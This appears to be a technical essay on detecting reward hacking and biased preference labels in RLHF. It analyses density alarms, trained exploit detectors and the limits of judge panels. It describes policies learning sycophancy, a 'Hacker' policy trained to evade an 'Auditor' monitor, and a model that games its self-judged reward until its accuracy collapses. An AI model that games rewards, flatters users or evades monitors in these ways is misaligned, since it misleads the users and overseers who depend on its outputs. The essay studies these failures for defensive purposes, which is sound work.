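Nothing on the list covers false statements, flattery or unjustified confidence. A fluent wrong answer that stays on topic would pass, even if GPT-4 could recognize the error. Adding accuracy to the list would help only with errors GPT-4 could recognize, so mistakes it shared with the raters would still go uncounted.

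If the policy wrote more confident wrong answers and they resembled the reference policy's ordinary output, the plots would count them as normal responses and would seem to support the claim that normal responses stay close. So the experiments show that distance detects repetition, needless refusal and irrelevance, at least in these models. These are real failures of RLHF, and it is useful to catch them automatically. But the reference policy presumably wrote such responses much less often, which makes them easier for a density alarm to detect than errors that resemble its ordinary output.

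When Miao and colleagues repeated the analysis inside an ordinary reward model, the outliers were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to exploits. They conclude that the pattern is specific to the bottleneck's representation and that their alarm should be used only there. A developer can still optimize the policy against an ordinary reward model and train a bottleneck model purely as a monitor, as Miao and colleagues did in some runs. Whether an outlier indicates an exploit depends on which features the representation keeps and how it arranges them.

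### An early benchmark with a trusted policy

Density alarms for policies predate this work on chatbots. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built a benchmark called Polynomaly from simulations of road traffic and of a government's response to COVID-19. They gave each policy a flawed, hand-written reward. In one traffic task, the policy controlled some of the cars and earned reward for high average speed instead of short journeys. Large policies stopped their own cars from merging onto the main road, which sped up traffic there but left the passengers in those cars stationary.

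The detector was meant to classify policies as acceptable or problematic without access to the true reward. It compared each policy with a trusted one, which humans had verified as acceptable though it was not the best possible. At regular intervals in a simulation, the detector measured how much the two policies differed in the probabilities they assigned to each action in the current situation. It used either the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence, or the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. It then took the mean or the range of these values over the run.

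The benchmark contains 74 policies, of which 38 are problematic. The last three columns give the AUROC, for which 50% is chance:

| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, only some roads measured | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
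| Merging traffic, speed instead of journey time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Second traffic setting, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. Switching from the mean to the range of the Hellinger distance raised the COVID-19 result from 59.5% to 88.1% but lowered one of the traffic results from 74.6% to 57.1%, so a developer facing a new task would not know which to use. The samples are also small. The COVID-19 figures come from 42 pairings of a problematic policy with an acceptable one, and the researchers left out policies of ambiguous quality, which probably made the task easier.

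These policies had no raters or learned reward model, so the results do not carry over directly to RLHF. Another important difference is that RLHF may not have a trusted policy. A language model's reference policy is only where training began, and nobody has necessarily verified that its behaviour is acceptable.

### Detectors trained on known exploits

More recent work often trains a detector on examples of exploits instead of measuring distance. Beigi and colleagues train a policy, the Hacker, to earn high scores from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection by a classifier, the Auditor. The Auditor takes the reward model's internal representation as input and learns to separate the Hacker's exploits from good responses. Its AUROC averaged 0.82 across three tests, which covered sycophancy, excessive length and programs that cheat on coding tests. On the 1,000 high-scoring responses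 described earlier, the average probability it assigned to a response being genuine was 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits.

The experiment also showed that exploits were concentrated in part of the policy's output. Late in training, 26% to 42% of responses, depending on the test, had moved into the region that the Auditor associates with exploits. This favours per-response alarms over KL divergence, which averages the affected responses with all the others.

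A trained detector may recognize only the kinds of exploit it was trained on. An Auditor trained on either sycophancy or excessive length detected the other fairly well (AUROC 0.75 to 0.77), but transfer to or from cheating on coding tests was much weaker (0.55 to 0.62). *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains a classifier on the internal activity of two versions of a policy model, one fine-tuned on ordinary answers and the other entirely on exploits. It then tests the classifier on versions whose training data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% exploits. These mixtures were new to the classifier, but the exploits came from the same dataset.

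Such detectors also need someone to decide which examples are good. Beigi and colleagues took the responses that raters preferred and checked them against separate measures of success for each task. They acknowledge that failures caused by flaws in the preference data may need a different remedy.

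## Why density alarms cannot identify label error

A density alarm is easy to run because it needs only a reference sample and nobody has to judge which responses are good. For the same reason, its inputs contain no information about whether the raters were right. Two arguments make this limitation precise. The weaker one applies to alarms that use only prompts and responses, and the stronger one applies to any monitor that relies on the labels, the reward model and the policy.

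### Alarms that read only prompts and responses

The weaker argument has three premises:

1. The alarm's reading depends only on a sample of prompts and responses and on a reference sample of the same kind.
2. The policy and the reference sample are the same whether the labels are sound or biased.
3. Sound and biased labels differ only in which response the raters choose from each pair.

Suppose the alarm turns $n$ prompts and responses into a single reading $A$, and fires when $A$ exceeds a threshold $t$. If the draws are independent, the probability of a particular sample is

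$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i)\,\pi(y_i\mid x_i).$$

The labels appear nowhere in this expression, so

$$P(A > t \mid \text{sound labels}) = P(A > t \mid \text{biased labels}).$$

A density alarm that flags 10 of every 1,000 responses when the labels are sound will also flag 10 of every 1,000 when they are biased. As a test for biased labels, it has an AUROC of exactly 50%. A developer who estimates a 30% chance that the labels are biased should keep that estimate whether or not the alarm fires.

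The alarm may still flag flattering responses, and may flag nearly all of them if flattery was rare in the reference sample. But it would flag the same responses if flattery really improved the answers.

The second premise is the most restrictive. Optimizing against different labels usually produces a different policy, so label error can affect the alarm through the policy's outputs. Labels can also influence the reference sample if developers first train the policy on preferred responses, as Eisenstein and colleagues did. The argument therefore applies only to a fixed policy and a fixed reference sample, with two possible sets of labels.

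The first premise also excludes several monitors in common use. The energy score, ensemble disagreement and Miao and colleagues' Mahalanobis distance all depend on weights that the reward model learned from the labels. An information bottleneck, for example, should keep information about flattery only if flattery affects how raters label responses. With different labels, the same responses could therefore lie at different distances, and the alarm could fire at different rates. KL divergence satisfies the premise once the two policies are fixed, and so does a distance measured in a representation learned from general text alone.

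Such a difference would show that the raters responded to flattery. It would not show that they were wrong to do so.

### Two worlds with the same data

The stronger argument keeps the labels the same and changes the target. Take the flattering response from earlier, which leads by 0.3 points under $\tilde r$. This lead has at least two possible explanations:

| | Flattery helps | Raters are biased |
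|---|---|---|
| True lead of the flattering response | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Bonus that raters give flattery | 0 | +0.5 |
| Lead under $\tilde r$ | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Comparisons won | 57% | 57% |
| Share of responses before and after optimization ($\beta = 0.5$) | 50%, 65% | 50%, 65% |
| Change in average true score | +0.04 | −0.03 |

Raters' choices depend only on $\tilde r$, so any dataset is equally probable in both worlds. Training on the same data with the same random seed produces the same reward model, with the same scores and internal activity, and that reward model leads to the same policy. A monitor that uses only the data, the reward model and the policy will therefore raise alarms equally often in both worlds. If it raises a false alarm 5% of the time when flattery helps, it will detect the bias only 5% of the time when the raters are wrong.

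This argument applies even when the policy is not held fixed, because identical labels lead to identical policies. It also applies to any monitor, however sophisticated, including a neural network that examines every weight of the reward model. The number 0.5 is arbitrary, since for any number $b$ the labels are consistent with a target of $\tilde r - bF$, where $F$ marks flattering responses. $F$ could equally mark long answers, confident ones, or some unnamed combination of features.

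Suppose two companies buy the same preference dataset. One is building a companionship app and wants its users to feel supported, while the other is building a medical reference service and wants accurate answers. They could train identical reward models on it, yet the labels might be sound for the first company and systematically wrong for the second. Nothing in the dataset shows which target a company has.

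Labels can still change someone's estimate of the raters' bias. Suppose flattering answers lead by one point under $\tilde r$. Before seeing this, a developer has independent normal priors for the answers' true advantage and the raters' bias, both with mean zero, and with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1 respectively. This developer should attribute $1/(1 + 0.25) = 80\%$ of the lead to bias. A colleague with the two standard deviations reversed should attribute only 20% to bias. A million more labels would make the estimate of the lead more precise, but would not reduce their disagreement about how much of it is bias.

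### Moving a function from the error to the target

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab prove a version of this result for several judges, which may be reward models or language models that grade answers. In the notation used here, judge $j$ gives the score

$$r_j(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x,y).$$

The offset $b_j(x)$ is how generous the judge is to all responses to a prompt. The error $e_j(x,y)$ varies between responses and averages zero for each prompt. Now take any function $h(x,y)$ that also averages zero over the responses to each prompt. Add it to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

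$$\big(r^* + h\big) + b_j + \big(e_j - h\big) = r^* + b_j + e_j.$$

Every score is the same as before, and so is every difference between judges. But the true quality may now rank the responses differently.

Suppose half the responses to each prompt in the table above are flattering. Setting $h$ to +0.25 for those and −0.25 for the rest changes the true lead of a flattering response from −0.2 to +0.3 and removes the raters' bonus of 0.5. This turns the world with biased raters into the one where flattery helps. Requiring $h$ to average zero excludes no important cases, because adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change which is best.

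Adding more judges doesn't help, because the same $h$ is subtracted from every judge's error. Afrin and Shihab conclude that the scores cannot reveal a shared error "without an external anchor or additional structural assumptions". An external anchor is separate evidence about quality, and a structural assumption is an assumed limit on how judges can err.

### Five judges who agree and are wrong

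To see what disagreement does measure, suppose each judge's error is $e_j = c + u_j$, where all the judges share $c$, and $u_j$ is specific to one of them. These parts are independent, average zero, and the individual parts have the same variance. For $J$ judges, the variance of the panel's average error is

$$\operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

If the judges also have the same offset for each prompt, the expected disagreement, defined as the average squared gap between a judge's score and the panel's mean, is

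$$\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

The shared error counts in full towards the panel's mistake but contributes nothing to its disagreement. For two panels of five judges, this gives:

| Source of error | $\operatorname{Var}(c)$ | $\operatorname{Var}(u)$ | Variance of average error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared | 1 | 0.05 | 1.01 | 0.04 |
| Entirely individual | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

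Judges on the panel with mostly shared errors disagree one-twentieth as much as those on the other panel, but the variance of their average error is about five times as large. Increasing both panels to 100 judges would reduce that variance to 0.01 for the panel with individual errors but leave it at about 1 for the panel with mostly shared errors.

This can mislead a developer comparing two answers. Suppose a flattering answer has a true quality of 1, and five judges score it 2.9, 3, 3, 3 and 3.1. An accurate answer has a true quality of 2, and the same judges score it 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. The flattering answer's average is one point higher. The conservative rule described earlier, which subtracts one standard deviation from each average, increases that lead to about 1.6 points. The judges agree more closely on the answer they overrate, so the rule subtracts less from its score.

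Optimization makes the shared error more harmful because it favors responses that the panel overrates. For best-of-$K$ sampling, Afrin and Shihab prove that if the panel's average error has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$, the chosen response's score exceeds its true quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, apart from any offset. With normal errors and $K = 16$, this limit is about 2.4 points for the panel with mostly shared errors and 1.1 for the other panel.

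They also measured a panel of four reward models from three model families. The models' errors were so correlated that averaging the four reduced the variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent models would. But they had no direct measure of true quality, so they used another reward model as the reference. They prove that independent noise in such a reference looks exactly like an error shared by every model in the panel, so the figure of 1.5 may be too low.

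### Several raters per comparison

The best-known structural assumption is that raters make mistakes independently given the true answer. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, used a model with this assumption to estimate individual raters' error rates in patient records without knowing the true answers. The algorithm alternates between estimating the true answers from the current error rates and re-estimating the error rates from those answers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes the model as a workhorse of crowdsourcing and identifies independence given the truth as its key assumption.

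One label per comparison is not enough to determine how often raters err. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2023), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, give an example that carries over to preference labels. Suppose raters choose the flattering answer in 70% of comparisons of a certain kind. The flattering answer may always be better, with raters wrongly rejecting it 30% of the time. Or it may be better in only 70% of comparisons, with raters wrongly rejecting it in 10% of those and wrongly choosing it in 23.3% of the others. The second explanation gives the same 70% rate, since $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.233 = 0.70$.

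With several raters, a developer can also use the way their votes vary together. Let $\mu$ be the share of comparisons in which the flattering answer is truly better. Raters choose it with probability $p_1$ when it is better and $p_0$ when it is worse, and $\delta = p_1 - p_0$. Code a vote for the flattering answer as 1 and any other as 0. If the votes are independent given the truth, then

$$\begin{aligned}
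\text{average vote } m &= p_0 + \delta\mu,\\
\text{covariance of two raters' votes} &= \delta^2\mu(1-\mu),\\
\mathbb{E}\big[(V_1-m)(V_2-m)(V_3-m)\big] &= \delta^3\mu(1-\mu)(1-2\mu),
\end{aligned}$$

where $V_1$, $V_2$ and $V_3$ are three raters' votes on the same comparison. These are three equations for three unknowns, $\mu$, $p_0$ and $p_1$. One or two raters would provide too few equations.

In the second explanation above, the three quantities are 0.70, 0.093 and −0.025. Squaring the third and dividing by the cube of the second cancels $\delta$ and leaves $(1-2\mu)^2/[\mu(1-\mu)] \approx 0.76$, so $\mu$ is either 0.7 or 0.3.

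Liu, Cheng and Zhang prove the general result that three labels are necessary and sufficient to determine the error rates when the true answer is uncertain and the labels are independent, carry information about the true answer, and have the same error rates. The error rates are determined only up to swapping the names of the answers, which is why the calculation gives two values of $\mu$.

The votes fit two solutions equally well, and this ambiguity matters when labels are biased. If $\mu = 0.7$, raters are wrong in 14% of comparisons. If $\mu = 0.3$, they choose the flattering answer 23% of the time when it is better and 90% when it is worse, so they are wrong in 86% of comparisons. Liu, Cheng and Zhang suggest choosing between the solutions by assuming that no more than half the labels are wrong. This assumption is reasonable for most questions, but it can fail on comparisons where a bias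 outweighs quality.

A shared bias can also make the method fail by violating its independence assumption. Suppose the accurate answer is always better, but 70% of the flattering answers are smoothly written and the rest are clumsy. Raters choose the smooth flattering answers 90% of the time and the clumsy ones 23.3% of the time. If their votes are independent given the writing style, the pattern of votes is identical to the one above, however many raters vote. The method treats writing style as if it were the correct label, so it estimates that the flattering answer is better in 70% of comparisons and that raters are wrong in 14%, when they are actually wrong in 70%.

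In this example, when one rater is wrong, a second is also wrong 83% of the time instead of the usual 70%. Their mistakes are therefore correlated, but a developer would need the true answers to detect the correlation.

### Evidence on independent and shared mistakes

The independence assumption can work well. In *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, Hanada and Futami (2026) studied how to check a model's predicted probabilities when annotators make mistakes. They point out that an excess of positive labels may mean either that the model's probabilities are too low or that the annotators say yes too readily. Their method estimates each annotator's error rates and corrects for them. It assumes that annotators err independently given the truth and that their error rates do not vary with the model's score.

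The first experiment used simulated annotators who met these conditions. On one public dataset, ACSIncome, the original models had an average calibration error of 6.6%. Adjusting the models to match the averaged labels raised the error to 9.2%, while adjusting them to match the corrected labels lowered it to 0.8%.

The next experiment used real people's labels, three per photograph, to predict whether each photograph showed an animal or a vehicle. Adjusting the model to match the averaged labels reduced the apparent calibration error from 2.8% to 0.45%, but increased the error against the dataset's reference labels. The corrected version reduced the error against the reference labels, although nobody had verified that the people's mistakes were independent. This is probably a favourable case, because few people have a reason to prefer calling a truck an animal, whereas many enjoy flattery,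 which could bias their ratings of a model's responses.

The case is much less favourable when the judges are language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer from 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if the judges were independent. The models all gave the same answer on 319 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong.

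The mistakes also had a direction. The models chose "contradiction" too often, and this accounted for about half of the errors on the 51 questions. The panel was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% for independent judges with the same individual error rates. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the usual formula for the effective number of votes gives

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

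Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may make mistakes that are less alike. But Kohli's test would count a bias as correct if most of the 100 people shared it.

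### Choosing which shared factor is quality

Some methods allow for mistakes that judges share, and instead assume a particular model of how scores arise. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models judges' scores as a mixture of true quality and shared influences, such as a preference for long answers, and estimates these hidden factors from how the scores vary together. Across 12 public benchmarks, it reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining judges, so scores alone can help when its model of the scores is approximately right.

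The method finds several factors, but identifying which one is quality requires other information. By default, it treats the factor that explains the most shared variation as quality. If the judges respond mainly to flattery, that factor would be flattery. Optimization could make this mistake more likely by leaving answers that are about equally accurate and differ mainly in tone.

For continuous scores, the main guarantee also requires the judges' weights on the factors to be orthogonal. If each judge has one weight for quality and one for flattery, the products of each judge's two weights must sum to zero across judges. This is impossible if every judge rewards both quality and flattery, because every product is then positive. The method tolerates small departures from orthogonality, but the departure is large when every judge rewards flattery.

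Afrin and Shihab compared CARE with other ways of combining five judges' scores for answers to grade-school mathematics problems. When used to choose among 32 candidate answers, CARE did no better than a plain average of the scores. But the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the test could have missed a modest improvement.

Information about the raters can support other assumptions. Suppose a dataset records how long each rater took. On the same comparisons, hurried raters choose the flattering answer 60% of the time and patient raters choose it 45% of the time. If both groups were meant to apply the same standard, at least one is making a systematic error. Most developers would suspect the hurried raters, probably correctly, but they would do so because they believe people judge better with more time. The labels are equally consistent with the patient raters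 making the error by overthinking.

*Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) explains that when error rates vary from item to item, noisy labels do not determine those rates without further assumptions, such as an upper limit on the error rate. A strict enough limit would rule out, by assumption, the comparisons in which most raters are wrong.

### What a pretrained model has already learned

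Pretraining on general text may have taught a reward model that antibiotics do not cure colds, even if raters prefer the answer that recommends them. It seems a monitor could use that knowledge to detect label error without new labels.

Text such as medical textbooks and trial reports can help identify label error, but only because it is information from outside the raters' labels. Raters who wrongly believe that antibiotics cure colds might make the same choices as well-informed raters in a world where antibiotics do cure them. The textbooks and trial reports would differ between the two worlds, however, and so would a model trained on them. This extra evidence comes from doctors and researchers, whose mistakes may differ from the raters'.

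A density alarm makes poor use of what a language model has learned about medicine. The probability the model assigns to a sentence reflects how people write, and people often write down misconceptions, so a popular falsehood may get a higher probability than an obscure truth. To use the model's medical knowledge, a developer has to ask it whether an answer is correct, which makes the model another judge.

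Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested how well such a judge works in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on grade-school mathematics. The reward was the probability that the model answered yes when asked whether its own solution was correct. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a version trained with the true answers. The pretrained model evidently contained useful information about correctness that did not come from preference labels.

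When training continued much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and call it the only logical conclusion, and as a judge it marked such solutions correct. Averaging its judgments with those of three other small models did not prevent the collapse, because the model found wrong solutions that most of the judges rated correct.

A pretrained model's mistakes are most likely to match the raters' mistakes when both come from the same source. A misconception that is common among the public is probably common in the training text too. A chatbot used as a judge has often had its own preference training, perhaps with raters who had similar tastes. Further training on biased labels can also teach a model to reward an answer that it would previously have classified as false.

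For some questions, the text doesn't determine what counts as an error. The companionship app and the medical service could start from the same pretrained model, and nothing in its training data would show which of them was meant to give comforting answers. For mathematics, where the target is clear, Rentschler and Roberts found that showing the judge the true answer for 1% of the training problems largely prevented the collapse.

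## When exploiting label error also shifts the responses

The argument so far has compared two explanations of the same policy, but optimizing against biased labels changes the policy. The policy then produces more of whatever the raters overrate, so an alarm that compares its output with the reference policy's may well fire. This is the main objection to the claim that density alarms catch only covariate shift.

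There is good evidence that optimization selects for overrated responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, tested best-of-$n$ on grade-school mathematics with a public reward model. As $n$ grew, accuracy first rose and then fell. They explain that the reward model's errors at the extreme of the response distribution can lead best-of-$n$ to choose high-scoring but poor answers.

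### One flattering answer in twenty

Suppose 5% of the reference policy's answers flatter the user. The reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly, and it scores every flattering answer above all the others. In truth, every flattering answer is worse than all the others. Otherwise the reward model ranks answers correctly.

Best-of-16 returns an answer without flattery only if none of the 16 candidates flatters the user, which happens with probability $0.95^{16} \approx 44\%$. It therefore returns a flattering answer 56% of the time, about 11 times as often as the reference policy.

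The system samples each of these flattering answers from the reference policy and returns it unchanged, so someone reading just one could not tell whether it came from best-of-16 or from the reference policy alone.

The table shows results for different values of $n$. A win rate is the chance that the selected answer is better than a fresh answer from the reference policy, as judged by either the reward model or the target.

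| $n$ | Flattering answers | Win rate by the reward model | True win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 19% | 80% | 66% | 0.6 |
| 16 | 56% | 94% | 43% | 1.8 |
| 64 | 96% | 98% | 7% | 3.2 |

By the reward model's own standard, the win rate is $n/(n+1)$. The true win rate needs two corrections. When the selected answer is flattering, the reward model wrongly counts it as better than the 95% of answers that do not flatter. When the selected answer is not flattering, the reward model wrongly counts it as worse than the 5% that do. This gives

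$$\frac{n}{n+1} - 0.95\,(1 - 0.95^n) + 0.05 \cdot 0.95^n.$$

The true win rate peaks at $n = 4$ and drops below 50% at $n = 13$. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall with their gold model, but here the reward model has no learning error. A curve with this shape is therefore not enough to show that a policy has left the region covered by the labels.

### Best-of-n raises a probability at most n-fold

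There is a strict limit on how unusual the selected answers can be. Best-of-$n$ can return a response $y$ only if $y$ is among the $n$ candidates. Each candidate is $y$ with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. If $\pi_n$ is the policy that best-of-$n$ produces, then

$$\pi_n(y\mid x) \;\le\; 1 - \big(1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)^n \;\le\; n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

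The proof also works for a set of responses. If 1% of the reference policy's answers fall in the set, at most $n$% of the selected answers can fall in it.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability, which also shows when the limit is nearly reached. Let $a$ be the chance that a draw from the reference policy scores no higher than $y$, and $b$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same score, $a - b = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and

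$$\pi_n(y\mid x) = a^n - b^n = (a-b)\,\big(a^{n-1} + a^{n-2}b + \dots + b^{n-1}\big).$$

The second bracket contains $n$ terms, none of them greater than 1, so the ratio is at most $n$. It comes close to $n$ only for rare responses near the top of the ranking, where $a$ and $b$ are both almost 1.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses the same fact to bound the harm from a faulty reward model. If the reward model misranks a share $\varepsilon$ of pairs of reference answers, the win rate measured with it differs from the true win rate by at most $n\varepsilon$. In the flattery example, $\varepsilon$ is 9.5%, the share of pairs with exactly one flattering answer. At $n = 4$ the bound is 38 percentage points, while the actual gap is about 14. At $n = 16$ the bound exceeds 100 points, so it is no longer useful.

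### What a per-response alarm can catch

Now consider any alarm that judges one answer at a time and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. The answers that would set it off make up 1% of the reference policy's output. By the $n$-fold limit, they make up at most 16% of the answers that best-of-16 selects. (The tighter form of the limit gives $1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 15\%$.)

The alarm reaches that rate only if the answers it flags also have the highest scores. If it flags a random fifth of the flattering answers and nothing else, it fires on 11% of the selected answers. If it measures something unrelated to the reward, it still fires on only 1% of them.

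A better detector would not help, because flattery was already fairly common. Even a detector that recognized flattery perfectly could flag only a fifth of the flattering answers, since flagging all of them would raise the false-alarm rate to 5%.

Reinforcement learning has no such limit. If a kind of answer makes up 1% of the reference policy's output and scores three points above everything else, optimizing with $\beta = 0.5$ multiplies its odds by about 400 and raises its share to 80%. An alarm that flagged all of those answers and only those would then fire on most responses. Eisenstein and colleagues saw their trained policies drift visibly towards lists and longer summaries. So a per-response alarm has a better chance of reacting to label error in reinforcement learning, provided that the overrated answers were initially rare.

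### What a batch alarm can catch

Counting flattering answers in a batch works much better than judging answers one by one. For example, an alarm that examines 20 answers and fires if at least five are flattering will fire about 0.3% of the time on the reference policy's output and 99.9% of the time on best-of-16 output.

Developers can use a per-response alarm as a batch alarm by counting its flags, as Miao and colleagues do with their outlier proportion. Among 1,000 answers, the count could rise from 10 to as many as 149. But if flattery doesn't affect the distance the alarm measures, the count may stay near 10 however many answers flatter the user.

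Batches also show which answers have disappeared. Best-of-$n$ can make a response at most $n$ times more likely, but it can make one almost arbitrarily unlikely. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the KL divergence in both directions. For $n = 16$, the usual bound on the divergence of the selected answers from the reference policy is 1.8 nats, while the bound in the opposite direction is $n - 1 - \log n$, or about 12.2 nats. Much of the change is therefore in answers the policy no longer produces, which a per-response alarm cannot detect because it examines only the answers the policy does produce.

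Real biases are often weaker than the one in the example. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses by 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected human choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. If flattery raised the chance of winning from 50% to 56%, its lead would be 0.24 points, and reinforcement learning with $\beta = 0.5$ would raise its share from 5% to only 7.9%. A batch alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate would need about 1,100 answers to detect this change 95% of the time. That is still practical in training, where a policy writes far more answers.

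### The same alarm on better answers

Suppose that 5% of the reference policy's answers are excellent rather than flattering, and that the reward model correctly ranks them above the rest. Best-of-16 returns an excellent answer 56% of the time. A batch alarm that counts these answers still fires 99.9% of the time, but the true win rate is now 94% instead of 43%.

KL divergence has the same limitation, as the example of the confident wrong answers showed. The usual formula for best-of-$n$ depends only on $n$, and Beirami and colleagues show that it is an upper bound. With only two equally likely answers, the true value never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, while the formula keeps growing with $n$ without limit. For long texts, however, each response is very improbable and the formula is nearly exact, so best-of-16 has a divergence of about 1.8 nats whether the reward model ranks responses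 by flattery, by excellence or in some fixed arbitrary order.

An alarm can also go off when a policy has both improved and picked up a fault. At $n = 4$ in the original example, the true win rate peaks at 66%, but the share of flattering answers has almost quadrupled. An alarm that counts flattering answers would usually go off with a sample of 100 answers. Stopping at $n = 4$ would be sensible, but stopping at the first sign of change would have missed most of the improvement.

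A developer who builds an alarm for flattery has already decided that flattery is bad. That judgment is reasonable, but it didn't come from the reference sample or the raters' labels.

### Which way the policy drifts

In the flattery example, the reward model ranks flattering answers above all others, so optimization could only make flattery more common. Real reward models score some flattering answers highly and others poorly. Shapira and colleagues work out whether optimization then makes flattery more or less common.

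Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let $A$ equal 1 if a response endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let $w = e^{\hat r/\beta}$ be the weight that reinforcement learning gives the response. The optimized policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,w$, so the change in the rate of agreement is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A\,w]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]} - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(A,\,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}.$$

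Agreement becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive, meaning that the reference policy's agreeing responses have a higher average weight than its correcting ones. The covariance depends on the reference policy and the learned reward but not on whether the user's belief is correct, so the same scores would produce the same drift either way.

When optimization is weak, $\beta$ is large and $w$ is close to $1 + \hat r/\beta$. If $p$ is the reference policy's rate of agreement, the change is then approximately

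$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\hat r \mid A = 1] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\hat r \mid A = 0]\Big).$$

Under weak optimization, agreement rises if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting responses, and falls if they have a lower one. This is the mean-gap condition. With $p = 50\%$, $\beta = 2$ and a gap of half a point in favor of agreeing responses, agreement rises by about six percentage points.

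For best-of-$n$, the change is exactly $n\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(A, U^{n-1})$, where $U$ is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than the given response. For flattery in the original example, this formula gives the increase of 51 percentage points, from 5% to 56%.

Strong optimization can reverse the direction of the shift, because $w$ grows fastest for the highest rewards. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses agree and half are corrections. Every agreeing response scores 1. Nine in ten corrections score 0, and the rest are outstanding and score 3. Agreement therefore scores 0.7 points higher on average. With $\beta = 2$, agreement rises from 50% to 55%. Under stronger optimization, with $\beta = 0.5$, it falls to 15%, because most of the policy's responses are now outstanding corrections. An alarm that fired at both settings would have detected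 a harmful change at $\beta = 2$ and a good one at $\beta = 0.5$.

### Shapira and colleagues' experiments

To measure the mean gap, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added pressure towards a wrong answer. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others challenged a correct reply with "Are you sure?" For each prompt they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models trained on human preferences.

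The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" challenges and similar across three reward models ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

They then tested whether the gap predicted how another policy would change. As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ made that policy more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic on prompts where it favoured correction. The policy was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning.

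The test supports the theory's prediction about direction, but the gap may not measure only a preference for agreement. The researchers obtained the two sets of responses by giving the model different instructions, and the instruction to support the user may also have made its tone more encouraging. They acknowledge that reward models may have been responding partly to this tone.

Because the drift goes both ways, a batch alarm that averages over all prompts could miss it. Suppose the reference policy agrees with half of all mistaken users. Optimization raises agreement to 80% on the 35% of prompts where the reward model scores agreement higher, and lowers it to 34% on the rest. The overall rate stays at about 50%, even though the policy now endorses most of the false beliefs in the first group. When Sharma and colleagues optimized responses against the reward model used to train Anthropic's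 Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy similarly increased while others decreased.

### When the reference policy already has the fault

If the reference policy always endorses a particular false belief, the factor $p(1-p)$ in the formula is zero and optimization cannot change the rate of agreement. There is then no shift to detect, even if the raters are badly biased and the reward model reproduces their bias exactly.

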